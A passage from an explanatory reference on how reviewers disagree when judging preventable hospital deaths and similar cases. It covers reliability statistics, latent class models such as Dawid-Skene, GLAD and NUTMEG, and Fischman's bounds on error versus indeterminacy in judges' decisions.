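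The result estimates what the average reviewer would say, so it doesn't show that fewer than 1 per cent of deaths were in fact preventable. It also depends on the assumption, usual in models like this, that differences between cases follow a bell curve. If a few deaths followed gross blunders and were far from the rest, the model would probably pull them too far towards the middle. The adjustment also removes stable disagreement between reviewers along with their slips. If a third of physicians would always call a certain death preventable and the rest never would, the death falls below the cut-off, and the adjusted figures don't show that a consistent minority disagrees.

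A cut-off can also cause an undercount. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, imagine 100 deaths, each with a 20 per cent chance of being preventable. Better care would have averted about 20 of them, but none meet a 50 per cent cut-off. If each had a 60 per cent chance, better care would have averted 60, but all 100 meet the cut-off. They recommend keeping the percentages and multiplying their average by the number of deaths.

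The average British rating was 17.5 per cent, so this method would suggest about 33 preventable deaths among the 191, whereas the adjusted ratings put almost none above the cut-off. The two results measure different things, and both could be right. Random error distorts an average less than it distorts a count of extreme cases, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. They can't cancel fully near zero, since a reviewer can only overestimate how preventable a hopeless case was.

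The larger problem is that the method works only if the ratings are real probabilities. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues say there is no evidence that they are more than a ranking. If "20 per cent" only means "more preventable than 10 per cent", then 33 can't be treated as an estimate.

### Four reviewers for each of 480 deaths

Kobewka and colleagues included all 480 deaths at The Ottawa Hospital over three months and had four physicians, chosen at random from a pool of 13, rate each one from 0 to 100. All four read the same summary, so they couldn't disagree because one had found a page that another had missed. Even so, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.14, lower than in either the British or the US data. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four ratings would have a reliability of about 0.39. The paper reports 0.68, which is inconsistent with its single-reviewer figure.

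About 80 per cent of the 1,920 ratings were exactly zero, and only 2.6 per cent were above 50. This largely reflects strong agreement that most deaths were unpreventable, but some of the agreement could be due to chance. If each reviewer had given a zero to a random 80 per cent of deaths, all four would have agreed on zero for 41 per cent of all deaths.

The researchers therefore fitted a latent class model with two hidden groups of deaths. The larger group contained 91.6 per cent of deaths. A reviewer rated a death from this group in the lowest band (up to 25) 97 per cent of the time and above 50 only 0.6 per cent of the time. For the other 8.4 per cent of deaths, a reviewer's rating was in the lowest band 50 per cent of the time, between 26 and 50 about 25 per cent of the time, and above 50 only 25 per cent of the time. The researchers called this smaller group "possibly preventable" rather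 than "preventable" because reviewers usually rated even these deaths at 50 or below.

On these figures, if the cut-off is 50, two reviewers would give opposite verdicts on 37.5 per cent (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) of the possibly preventable deaths and on about 1.2 per cent of the others. The possibly preventable deaths are only one in twelve of all the deaths but account for about three-quarters of the disagreements.

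So disagreement is concentrated in a few cases, but they don't look like borderline cases in the usual sense. If a death were close to the cut-off and reviewers made only small errors, most ratings would be near 50. But in the possibly preventable group, the lowest band was the most common, and reviewers used the top band, above 75, as often as the band just above the cut-off. A bell curve that matches the two lower bands is centred at 25 with a standard deviation of about 37 points. One standard deviation on either side of the cut-off would cover 13 to 87, most of the scale.

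That spread probably overstates the disagreement over any single death, because the group may mix deaths that most reviewers would rate at 5 with deaths that most would rate at 80. The model can't distinguish such a mix from wide disagreement over the same death. It also estimated the groups from the same ratings, so its grouping isn't independent evidence of which deaths are hard to rate.

The model assigned 31 deaths to the possibly preventable group, but there were only five for which at least half the reviewers thought the patient would probably have been alive three months later with better care. So reviewers who agree about the care can still disagree about whether "preventable" should include a death that better care would have delayed by only a few weeks.

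### Is the disagreement near the cut-off?

In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) reviewed a much larger sample of 3,400 deaths in England, using the six-point scale with the usual cut-off of 4. About 90 per cent of the deaths showed no sign of avoidability. The reviewers gave 115 deaths a grade of 2, 101 a 3, 74 a 4, 45 a 5 and 4 a 6.

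The number of deaths falls steadily as the avoidability grade rises, with no gap at the cut-off separating avoidable deaths from the rest. Of the 123 deaths counted as avoidable, 60 per cent are in the lowest grade that counts. If reviewers became slightly more lenient, the number counted as avoidable could fall by more than half without any change in care.

The share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2 per cent in the 2009 sample to 3.0 per cent in the 2012–13 sample. The share with at least slight evidence of avoidability fell proportionally much less, from 11.3 to 9.4 per cent. Hogan and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the change, including better care, sicker patients, new wording on the form, and reviewers who had become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

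The second reading of 486 of these deaths gave a kappa of 0.45, which is better than in most studies of this kind. Reviewers also consulted an expert on every death with some element of avoidability, to weed out false positives. This should reduce the overcount, but it would miss any preventable death that the first reviewer rated unavoidable.

Smaller studies show the same asymmetry. In *Trauma-related preventable death* (Mikdad, Hakkenbrak and colleagues, 2024), five specialists from different fields classified 36 deaths from severe injuries. All five agreed on 15 deaths, all of which they judged non-preventable. Most disagreements were between the neighbouring categories of non-preventable and potentially preventable. In *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch study, pairs of reviewers judged whether medical care had caused an injury. When one reviewer said that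 it had, the other agreed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when one said that it hadn't.

These results fit the claim that disagreement is concentrated near the cut-off. But that claim also predicts that reviewers will agree about clearly preventable deaths, and there were too few of those to test this. Hogan's reviewers graded four in 3,400 deaths as definitely avoidable, and Mikdad's panel had none. The data are equally consistent with reviewers agreeing when nothing went wrong and disagreeing whenever something might have.

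A hospital could test its reviewers' reliability by adding records in which the mistake is beyond dispute, such as a transfusion of the wrong blood type. But reviewers who agree that the care was terrible might still disagree about whether the death was preventable, because a very sick patient might have died anyway.

Rating preventability requires a judgment about the care and another about what would have happened with better care. Mikdad's panel had a kappa of 0.47 for agreement on whether the injuries were survivable, but only 0.30 on whether the death was preventable. Weather forecasters can improve over the years because they find out whether it rained, but reviewers never find out whether better care would have prevented a death. An evaluator therefore can't check a rating against the truth, and has to rely on a second look or on the criteria.

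Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in how strict the reviewers were. One specialist on Mikdad's panel reported errors in 3 of the 36 cases and another in 21. The panel came from five specialties, so some reviewers may have noticed problems that others weren't trained to see. Reporting errors in the most cases therefore doesn't show that a reviewer was careless.

The choice of reviewers can affect preventability ratings as much as the cases do. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity* compares studies of severe complications in pregnancy and childbirth in high-income countries. In one study of severe bleeding, external reviewers judged 55 per cent of cases preventable, while internal reviewers judged 22 per cent preventable. Internal reviewers may protect their colleagues, or they may better understand what was possible on the ward at the time.

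Definitions had a large effect too. Across the studies, 11 to 46 per cent of complications were preventable or potentially preventable. The range rose to 21 to 76 per cent when the count also included cases where care could have been better. Such complications are not rare, so noise alone would inflate these counts much less than it inflates counts of deaths.

### Rating the care instead

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues concluded in 2016 that it makes no sense to put a cut-off on ratings that only rank cases. They called it "hubristic" to estimate after the fact the probability that a death could have been prevented, and proposed that reviewers instead say how good the care was. Under this proposal, health systems could no longer count deaths due to poor care, but they could compare hospitals and follow changes over time.

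The proposal suits decision-quality review because it drops the part of the question that reviewers can't answer and keeps the part about what staff did. Reviewers would still know that the patient had died, so hindsight bias would remain. They might not agree with each other any more often.

*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial test. Several of the 2016 researchers, including Hofer, took part. Seventy-nine doctors reviewed 4,000 emergency admissions to 20 English hospital trusts, which run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and a second doctor reviewed 800 of them. The doctors rated how closely each patient's care matched best practice, from "completely" to "not at all".

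Agreement on quality was lower than on preventability, with a kappa of 0.105. For the number of errors, reliability was 0.026. The patients were ordinary admissions, most of whom survived, and reviewers gave 81 per cent of them one of the top two grades. There was therefore less variation to detect, so the lower agreement doesn't show that quality is harder to judge than preventability. But the results don't support the hope that a better question would by itself make reviewers agree.

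Bion and colleagues replied that they wanted to compare trusts, not judge individual patients, and that averages are more reliable. They used the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate a reliability of 0.854 for the average of 50 records from one trust. That seems too high, because the formula applies to 50 reviews of the same record. It would hold for 50 different patients only if care did not differ between patients in the same trust. The paper also compares the spread of the trusts' results with their margins of error, and attributes about 70 per cent of the spread to real differences.

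Even a stable average is hard to interpret. The two trusts with the lowest error rates were among the bottom three for quality of care, and across all 20 trusts the two measures were almost unrelated.

Comparing hospital trusts by preventable deaths is even harder because there are so few of these deaths. In 2015, the British government planned to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos calculated that these reviews would find less than one preventable death per hospital on average. The 2019 review estimated, from a single study, that a reliable comparison could need 200 to 300 reviews per hospital.

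NHS trusts later had to publish how many deaths they judged more likely than not to have been due to problems in care. In the first year, according to *NHS 'Learning from Deaths' reports*, the published shares ranged from 0 to 13 per cent, and 22 of the 222 trusts gave no figure. One of the 22 said it could not provide a reliable one.

Averages over many patients also don't help a hospital that has to tell a family whether a particular death was avoidable. The hospital may have only two or three conflicting reviews of that death.

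## Statistical models that separate hard cases from error-prone reviewers

When three reviewers disagree about one death, a hospital learns little from their votes alone. It learns more if the same reviewers have judged hundreds of other cases, because their record shows whose dissent usually deserves attention. A latent class model estimates each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of votes across cases. It assumes that each case has one hidden true category, such as "poor decision" or "acceptable decision".

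### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out the calculation for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Two numbers describe each reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of poor decisions that the reviewer calls poor, and specificity is the share of acceptable decisions that the reviewer passes. An evaluator who knew the true categories could simply count both. An evaluator who knew both numbers for every reviewer could work out the likely categories from the votes. Dawid and Skene start with neither, so they guess and then correct the guess:

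1. Guess the category of each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count the share of poor decisions and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each case is a poor decision.
4. Go back to step 2, counting a case with a probability of 70 per cent as 0.7 of a poor decision and 0.3 of an acceptable one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

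Dawid and Skene (1979) call the EM algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose that physicians A, B and C review 1,200 discharges, with the invented results below. The last two columns give the probability that the decision was poor, first as calculated after one round and then once the figures stop changing.

| Who called the decision poor | Discharges | After one round | Settled |
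|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 83 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B | 89 | 92% | 91% |
| C and one of the others | 54 | 54% | 33% |
| A alone or B alone | 162 | 13% | 11% |
| C alone | 163 | 1% | 1% |
| Nobody | 649 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Majority voting puts 226 discharges in the poor group, and C's sensitivity against that first guess is 0.61. This is too high because C's own vote helped to form the majorities. As the rounds continue, C's sensitivity falls to 0.50 and the number of poor decisions to 200, while A and B settle at 0.90 on both measures. With these estimates, when two of the three reviewers rate a decision poor, the chance that it was poor is 91 per cent if those two are A and B, but only 33 per cent if C is one of them.

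The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true category, so if A wrongly passes a poor decision, B is no more likely than usual to do the same. The invented counts satisfy this assumption exactly, but real reviewers' errors often won't, because a case that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the others.

If all reviewers have the same sensitivity, $S$, and specificity, $T$, only the number of votes matters. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are truly poor decisions. When $k$ of $n$ reviewers say yes, Bayes' rule gives

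$$P(\text{poor}) = \frac{\pi S^k (1-S)^{n-k}}{\pi S^k (1-S)^{n-k} + (1-\pi)(1-T)^k T^{n-k}}$$

The numerator is the chance that a case is poor and receives this particular set of votes. The denominator adds the chance that a case is acceptable and receives the same votes.

### Thirty physicians and the same 319 outcomes

In the study by Forster and colleagues, 30 physicians all judged the same 319 poor outcomes after discharge, deciding whether each was an adverse event, meaning one caused by medical care. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.26, and for some pairs it was below zero. All 30 agreed on just seven outcomes, and in each case they judged that care was not the cause. At most 28 physicians judged any one outcome to be an adverse event.

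The latent class model estimated that the physicians' sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and their specificity from 0.50 to 0.98. These estimates add information to a simple count of yes votes, as three of the physicians illustrate.

| Physician | Outcomes called adverse events | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 28% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| No. 8 | 27% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| No. 29 | 64% | 0.93 | 0.61 |

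Physicians 4 and 8 said yes about equally often, but physician 8 did barely better than chance, flagging 31 per cent of the adverse events and 23 per cent of everything else. Physician 29 said yes more than twice as often as physician 4 but told the two kinds of outcome apart just as well. If impressions follow a bell curve, as in Norris's model of judges, the average impressions of the two kinds of outcome are about 1.8 standard deviations apart for physicians 4 and 29 and only about 0.2 apart for physician 8. Physicians 4 and 29 therefore differ mainly in stringency, and a shared cut-off would bring them much closer together but do little for physician 8.

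Physician 1, who had the lowest sensitivity, called 6 per cent of the adverse events adverse, and also called 8 per cent of the other outcomes adverse. This physician may have read carelessly, or may have had their own standard for when care "causes" an outcome. The second explanation is possible because the "true" categories are only the ones that best explain the whole panel's votes.

Forster and colleagues also fitted a version in which all reviewers share a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, with about 46 per cent of outcomes being adverse events. Suppose that 14 of the 30 physicians say yes. Before any votes, the odds of an adverse event are 0.46/0.54 = 0.85. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.64/0.17 = 3.76, and each no multiplies them by 0.36/0.83 = 0.434. The result is

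$$0.85 \times 3.76^{14} \times 0.434^{16} \approx 150$$

Odds of 150 to 1 mean a probability of about 99 per cent, even though most of the panel voted no. The probability rises steeply with each extra yes vote, from 2 per cent with ten to 16 per cent with eleven, 62 per cent with twelve and 93 per cent with thirteen.

This happens because the model allows only two explanations. It predicts about 19 yes votes for an adverse event and about 5 for any other outcome. The probability of exactly 14 is 2.2 per cent in the first case and 0.012 per cent in the second. Neither explanation fits well, but 14 votes are about 180 times as likely under the first.

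A third kind of outcome would be a borderline case, in which each physician is as likely to say yes as no. Such a case gets 14 yes votes 13.5 per cent of the time, six times as often as an adverse event does. Suppose that one outcome in ten is borderline and the error rates on the rest stay the same. An outcome with 14 yes votes then has a 59 per cent chance of being borderline and a 41 per cent chance of being an adverse event, so the earlier near-certainty that it was an adverse event came from leaving out borderline cases.

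The seven unanimous outcomes are also evidence against the model. With a specificity of 0.83, all 30 physicians would clear an outcome that wasn't an adverse event only 0.4 per cent of the time ($0.83^{30}$), so we would expect fewer than one unanimous outcome among the roughly 171 in this group. Some outcomes must have been much more obviously due to disease than others.

The assumption also affects the total. A majority of the physicians called 111 outcomes adverse events, but the model's estimate of 46.4 per cent corresponds to 148. The roughly 37 extra adverse events come from outcomes that most reviewers said were not adverse events.

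Forster and colleagues themselves doubted that adverse events should be treated as all-or-none, because medical care usually contributes to an outcome by degrees. For example, wounds are much more likely to become infected after dirty surgery than after clean surgery, so an infection after clean surgery reflects more on the care. They thought this might explain some of the variation in the ratings, and asked for models that allow for it. Their six-point grades recorded how close each call was, but they converted the grades to yes or no before fitting the model.

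### Letting cases differ in difficulty

In item response theory, long used in educational testing, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the pupil and the difficulty of the question. The equivalent for reviewers is the earlier model of an impression and a cut-off, with a separate cut-off and error spread for each reviewer. Fitting this model to a whole panel's votes estimates the cut-offs and error spreads along with the strength of each case, so split votes on a case near everybody's cut-off don't count against anyone.

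GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, keeps the true categories and adds a difficulty for each case. The chance that reviewer $i$ labels case $j$ correctly is $1/(1 + e^{-a_i b_j})$, where $a_i$ is the reviewer's ability and $b_j$ is how easy the case is. On a very easy case, any reviewer with some ability is almost sure to be right. As $b_j$ approaches zero, everyone's chance approaches one half, so when reviewers split evenly, the model treats the case as hard and leaves its category open. That is a better answer than 99 per cent. However, GLAD still assumes that every hard case has a right answer, which abler reviewers are more likely to find, whereas an underdetermined case has no right answer.

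In *randomLCA*, Beath (2017) compared models with and without true categories on five dentists' readings of 3,869 dental X-rays for tooth decay. He scored them by BIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. The plain two-category model scored 15,022. It predicted that all five dentists would see decay in 58 X-rays, but they did so in 100. A model with two categories and varying difficulty within each predicted 102 and scored 14,945. The best score, 14,938, came from a model with no categories, in which decay varies continuously and each dentist has a different threshold.

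The choice of model determines whether the dentists count as making errors. In the model with two categories and varying difficulty, dentist 1 misses 60 per cent of decay, while dentist 5 misses only 14 per cent but reports decay in a third of healthy cases. In the continuous model, neither dentist has an error rate, because no X-ray is truly "decayed" or "healthy", and dentist 1 just has a higher threshold for reporting decay than dentist 5.

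Beath would choose the continuous model if nothing else were known, but the researchers who first fitted such models to the data assumed two distinct kinds of patient. The two models differ by about 6 in BIC, which is small compared with the gap to the plain model, and Beath notes that nobody had tested how reliable such scores are for choosing between models of this type. Assuming two categories has some appeal for a disease but less for the quality of a decision, which seems to vary by degrees, with a cut-off that somebody chose.

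### Letting groups of reviewers differ

Difficulty models still assume that all reviewers share a scale. If only a minority of physicians put a patient's wish to go home before his safety, they will disagree with the consensus whenever the two conflict, and a model that allows one correct answer per case will count their disagreement as inaccuracy.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each group of reviewers its own true answer on each case. The evaluator first sorts reviewers into groups, perhaps by profession. A reviewer then either gives their group's answer or, with a probability that differs from person to person, ignores the case and gives a careless one. A reviewer who matches their own group will therefore look reliable even if they disagree with other groups.

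The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Ordinary models recovered the majority's answers well, but did worse on the minority's the more often the groups truly disagreed. NUTMEG recovered both, though the minority's less accurately. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the true values at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE, its closest predecessor. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, so evaluators should be cautious when it finds a small share of divisive cases.

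Estimating a small group's answers also takes many labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG got 92 per cent of a minority's answers right when the minority made up 30 per cent of raters. If the minority made up 10 per cent, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item.

Ivey and colleagues tested the method on real ratings. They grouped people by gender, age, race or education and trained text classifiers on the cleaned labels. The method helped with judgments of politeness but made no significant difference with judgments of offensiveness. People disagree about what is offensive, such as whether swearing in an encouraging message counts, but these groupings apparently didn't capture that disagreement.

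The same problem may arise with reviewers of medical decisions, because the groups that matter could be defined by outlook, which staff lists don't record. Reviewers can be grouped by how they vote, but if the groups are small enough, the model finds no mistakes. With one reviewer per group, it takes each reviewer's votes as that group's true answers. The study by Jafari and colleagues, with three psychiatrists and three outlooks, is close to that limit. NUTMEG also doesn't allow for borderline cases within a group, so two like-minded reviewers who disagree on a close call will both be rated slightly unreliable.

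### Errors by the panel's standard and by one's own

Whether a judgment counts as an error depends on the standard used. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present a statistical framework with four sources of variation in labels: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, temporary conditions such as fatigue, and the annotator's interpretation of the item. They applied it to the sentence pairs of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose four annotators had judged every label and its reason a second time.

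The researchers first counted a label as an error if it differed from the label that won the most approval in the second round. By this standard, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own reason for it. By that standard, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92). Annotators who disagreed with the consensus on an ambiguous item usually stood by their reasons.

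The contrast is to be expected if ambiguous items permit more than one reading, but part of it comes from how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had approved reasons for more than one label. If someone rejects their own reason and nobody else defends that label, the item may no longer count as ambiguous. Withdrawn labels are therefore concentrated among the unambiguous items, while labels that depart from the consensus but keep some support are concentrated among the ambiguous ones. A cleaner test would have people who didn't label the items decide which are ambiguous.

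Whether annotators withdrew their labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Some pairs of annotators also approved each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign, but not proof, of real differences in interpretation. Two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, and specialists may differ from novices because they know more. The framework's estimate of temporary conditions is also weaker than it looks, because the two "trials" for each label were two ways of scoring it for error, not two occasions on which the person labelled the item.

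### One set of votes, two explanations

A model that attributes disagreement to hard cases and one that attributes it to error-prone reviewers can fit the same votes. Suppose three physicians review 1,000 discharges. All three fault 150 of them, two fault another 150, one faults another 150, and nobody faults the remaining 550. Either kind of model can reproduce these counts exactly.

| | Hard cases | Error-prone reviewers |
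|---|---|---|
| The discharges | 100 clearly poor, 500 clearly acceptable, 400 borderline | 344 poor, 656 acceptable |
| The physicians | Never wrong on a clear case; equally likely to say yes or no on a borderline one | Each misses 24% of poor decisions and condemns 6% of acceptable ones |
| A vote of two to one to condemn | Always a borderline case | 96% likely to be a poor decision |

A manager who adopts the second account will retrain physicians who did nothing wrong according to the first. Depending on the account, the family of a patient whose case drew a two-to-one vote will hear that the decision was almost certainly poor or that it was a close call.

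Three reviewers' yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The latent class model also has seven unknowns (the share of poor decisions and two error rates for each reviewer). It can therefore often fit the data perfectly, even if it is wrong. With two reviewers, the data provide only three numbers for five unknowns, and many different sets of error rates fit equally well. Beath notes that letting case difficulty vary in the model requires at least four reviewers.

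A fourth physician's votes would separate the two accounts in the table. If 400 cases are borderline, 15 per cent of discharges should get a two-to-two vote, compared with about 8 per cent if the physicians are error-prone. Real alternatives are usually harder to tell apart. For example, one model assumes that everyone gets certain cases right and errors occur only on the rest, while another assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from case to case. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish between such models, and that choosing the wrong one can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier work that ten tests or fewer are typically too few to tell these two models apart. A hospital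 won't routinely pay for ten reviews of every death. Split votes alone put some limits on reviewers' errors, but estimating each reviewer's sensitivity from them requires a model.

When every case does have a true category, the plain latent class model tends to underestimate reviewers' error rates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives conditions under which its estimates can't be higher than the real rates. The model infers the true categories from the votes and fits them to the votes as closely as possible, so a mistake that all the reviewers share becomes part of the estimated truth. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, used data on three hearing tests for 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The model estimated that the first test gave a false alarm in 12.9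 per cent of people with normal hearing, but the real figure was 40.1 per cent. It also underestimated the error rates of the other two tests.

Spencer's result doesn't cover panels that face many borderline cases, where the bias can be in the opposite direction. In the example with 400 borderline discharges, the model estimates a miss rate of 24 per cent for physicians who never misjudged a clear case.

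Spencer also asks what the "true" category is. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution didn't prove it, "guilty" is factually correct and "not guilty" is legally correct. Decision-quality review has the same ambiguity when a sensible discharge ends in death. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the hidden categories reflect the quality of the decision or the patient's outcome.

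### What data break the tie

The most direct remedy is to find out the right answer for some of the cases. According to a research summary from the US National Institutes of Health, a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd found that having definitive answers for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the choice between models. Koukounari and colleagues simulated tests for a parasitic disease and found that the models fitted poorly when few people were infected. They concluded that such settings need some definitive answers. Reviews of hospital deaths are in a similar position, since few of the deaths are preventable.

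No laboratory test can show whether a decision was good. Evaluators can use written test cases instead, but these measure carelessness, not each reviewer's threshold for a good decision. If evaluators apply the error rates from these cases to close calls, careful reviewers will look careless.

Another possibility is to use two batches of decisions with different shares of poor ones. If each reviewer's error rates are the same in both batches, two reviewers' judgments give six independent numbers for six unknowns. Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair used this method on 411 burglary and car-theft trials for which both the judge and the jury had reported a verdict. They estimated that judges never convicted an innocent defendant, but the standard error was 0.4, so the estimate was almost worthless even though there were as many numbers as unknowns. Spencer also doubted that error rates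 were constant, because the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial.

It is cheaper to collect more information from each reviewer. In a later study of 271 trials, Spencer used the verdicts of the judge and jury together with a rating of the evidence from each, on a three-point scale. The ratings raised the number of possible combinations from four to 36, enough to fit a model in which the verdicts depend on how strong the evidence looked. Medical reviewers already give grades, so a hospital only needs to keep them. In the example of the 1,000 discharges, grades of 3 and 4 on the split cases would favour the first account, and grades of 1 and 6 would count against it.

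The number of reviewers per case matters most for the cases used to test the model. A hospital that has the budget for 1,000 reviews could have two physicians read each of 500 records, or it could have ten physicians all read the same 40 records and spread the other 600 reviews over 300 more. The second plan covers fewer records but makes it much easier to tell whether disagreement comes from particular cases or particular physicians. The 40 records should be a random sample, because a set of notorious cases would make the whole batch look harder than it is.

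Adding reviewers does not separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Chew and colleagues recommend that evaluators collect repeated judgments from the same people and have them all judge the same items.

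## What a split panel proves about error and indeterminacy

A latent class model can turn split votes into error rates only by making assumptions about the cases, such as that each has one true category. Legal scholars can't easily assume that, because they disagree about whether every case has a right answer. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Joshua Fischman (2014) worked out what judges' decisions can establish even if that dispute isn't settled.

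In this framework, inconsistency is the probability that two judges picked at random would decide a randomly picked case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases that are underdetermined, meaning the law doesn't require one particular result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires, so a judge can't err in an underdetermined case.

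A researcher could measure inconsistency by having several judges decide the same cases. To measure indeterminacy or error, the researcher would have to know what the law requires. But if two judges give opposite verdicts, either the case is indeterminate or one of them is wrong, so a given amount of disagreement rules out some combinations of indeterminacy and error.

### What grant rates can establish

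In many courts each case goes to a single judge, so nobody sees how another judge would have decided it. But if the court assigns cases at random, the judges get a similar mix, so differences between their grant rates must come from the judges.

The rates at which two judges vote in a given direction put only loose limits on how often they disagree. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Given those figures, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases. Because they sat on the same cases, Fischman could look up the actual rate, which was 41 per cent.

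Similar reasoning sets a lower limit on error. Suppose a court has seven judges who grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of comparable claims, and suppose every claim has one right answer. A judge whose grant rate is 20 points away from the correct share must then get at least 20 per cent of claims wrong. The minimum average error is lowest if the correct share equals the median judge's rate, 30 per cent. The judges' rates are then 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points away from it, so their average error must be at least about 12.9 per cent.

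Average error is therefore at least 12.9 per cent. It is exactly 12.9 per cent only if the median judge is always right and each of the other judges errs in only one direction, either too strict or too lenient. The same seven rates are compatible with an average error of up to 87.1 per cent.

If instead no judge ever errs, at least 50 per cent of claims are underdetermined, because the strictest and most lenient judges must disagree on at least that many.

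Between these extremes, let $u$ be the share of claims that are underdetermined and $g$ the share in which the law requires a grant. A judge who never errs could grant any share from $g$ to $g + u$. A judge who grants a share $p$ must therefore err in at least

$$\max(g - p,\ 0) + \max(p - g - u,\ 0)$$

of all claims. For each value of $u$, Fischman averages this over the judges and chooses the $g$ that makes the average smallest. The results form a curve, and for the seven judges it passes through these points.

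| Underdetermined claims | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Combinations below the curve are impossible. Someone who thinks that a tenth of the claims are underdetermined and that the judges get 5 per cent of them wrong has to give up one of those beliefs. All combinations on or above the curve are possible, and the grant rates don't make any of them more likely than another.

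### Asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. Limiting the sample to one court, one year and one nationality made it more likely that the judges had comparable cases. Fischman counted withdrawn or abandoned claims as refusals, because applicants who drew a strict judge were more likely to give up, and excluding their claims would have made strict judges look more lenient than they were.

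Among judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, grant rates were spread from 2 to 89 per cent. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 27 and 52 per cent of claims. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20 per cent of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims were underdetermined, the judges still got at least 10 per cent wrong. At least 84 per cent of the claims would have to be underdetermined for none of the decisions to be wrong. These figures come from a conference draft of the article, in which Fischman warned that the treatment of sampling error needed correcting but expected the results to change little.

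The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better training and closer scrutiny by an appeal court should reduce errors. But if the law permits either result, it is less obvious why an appeal court or a better-trained judge should choose between them.

Other courts disagree less. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* (Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig, 2025) estimates that a different panel would have reached a different result in at least 8.4 per cent of 1,739 asylum appeals, which Swiss judges decided in panels of three. If every appeal has one right answer, one panel is wrong whenever two disagree, so the average error rate is at least 4.2 per cent. If no panel errs, at least 8.4 per cent of the appeals are underdetermined. The Swiss judges still differed in their views. Judges from the main left-wing party would have granted about 20 per cent of appeals and those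 from the main right-wing party about 5 per cent, but the other panel members moderated these differences.

### When everyone rates the same cases

Reviewers in a hospital often rate the same cases, which gives an evaluator more information than grant rates do. The calculation that extends Fischman's reasoning to such panels is original to this reference.

Suppose each case has one right answer and reviewers can only say yes or no. If three of five reviewers call a discharge poor and two call it acceptable, either the two or the three are wrong, so at least two-fifths of the verdicts on that case are mistaken. Across a batch, the average error rate is at least the average share of reviewers in the minority on each case. If we instead assume that reviewers never err, every case on which anyone dissented must be underdetermined.

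In the earlier example, three physicians judged 1,000 discharges and split two to one on 300 of them. If every discharge has a right answer, each split vote contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 300 of the 3,000 verdicts, or 10 per cent, are wrong. If nobody erred, at least 300 discharges are underdetermined. Both of the earlier explanations of these votes are consistent with these minimums. In the first, 400 discharges are borderline, and the physicians agree on 100 of them by chance. In the second, about 12 per cent of the physicians' verdicts are wrong.

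An independent estimate of either the error rate or the number of underdetermined cases narrows the possible range of the other. If a second review found that only 2 per cent of the verdicts on these discharges were errors, those errors could explain at most 60 of the 300 split votes, with one mistaken physician in each. At least 240 discharges would then have to be underdetermined.

For the 30 physicians who all judged the same 319 outcomes, the limits are as follows.

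| | From each physician's share of yes verdicts | From agreement on the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, if every outcome has one right answer | At least 12.6% | At least 21% |
| Underdetermined outcomes, if nobody errs | At least 61% | At least 98% |

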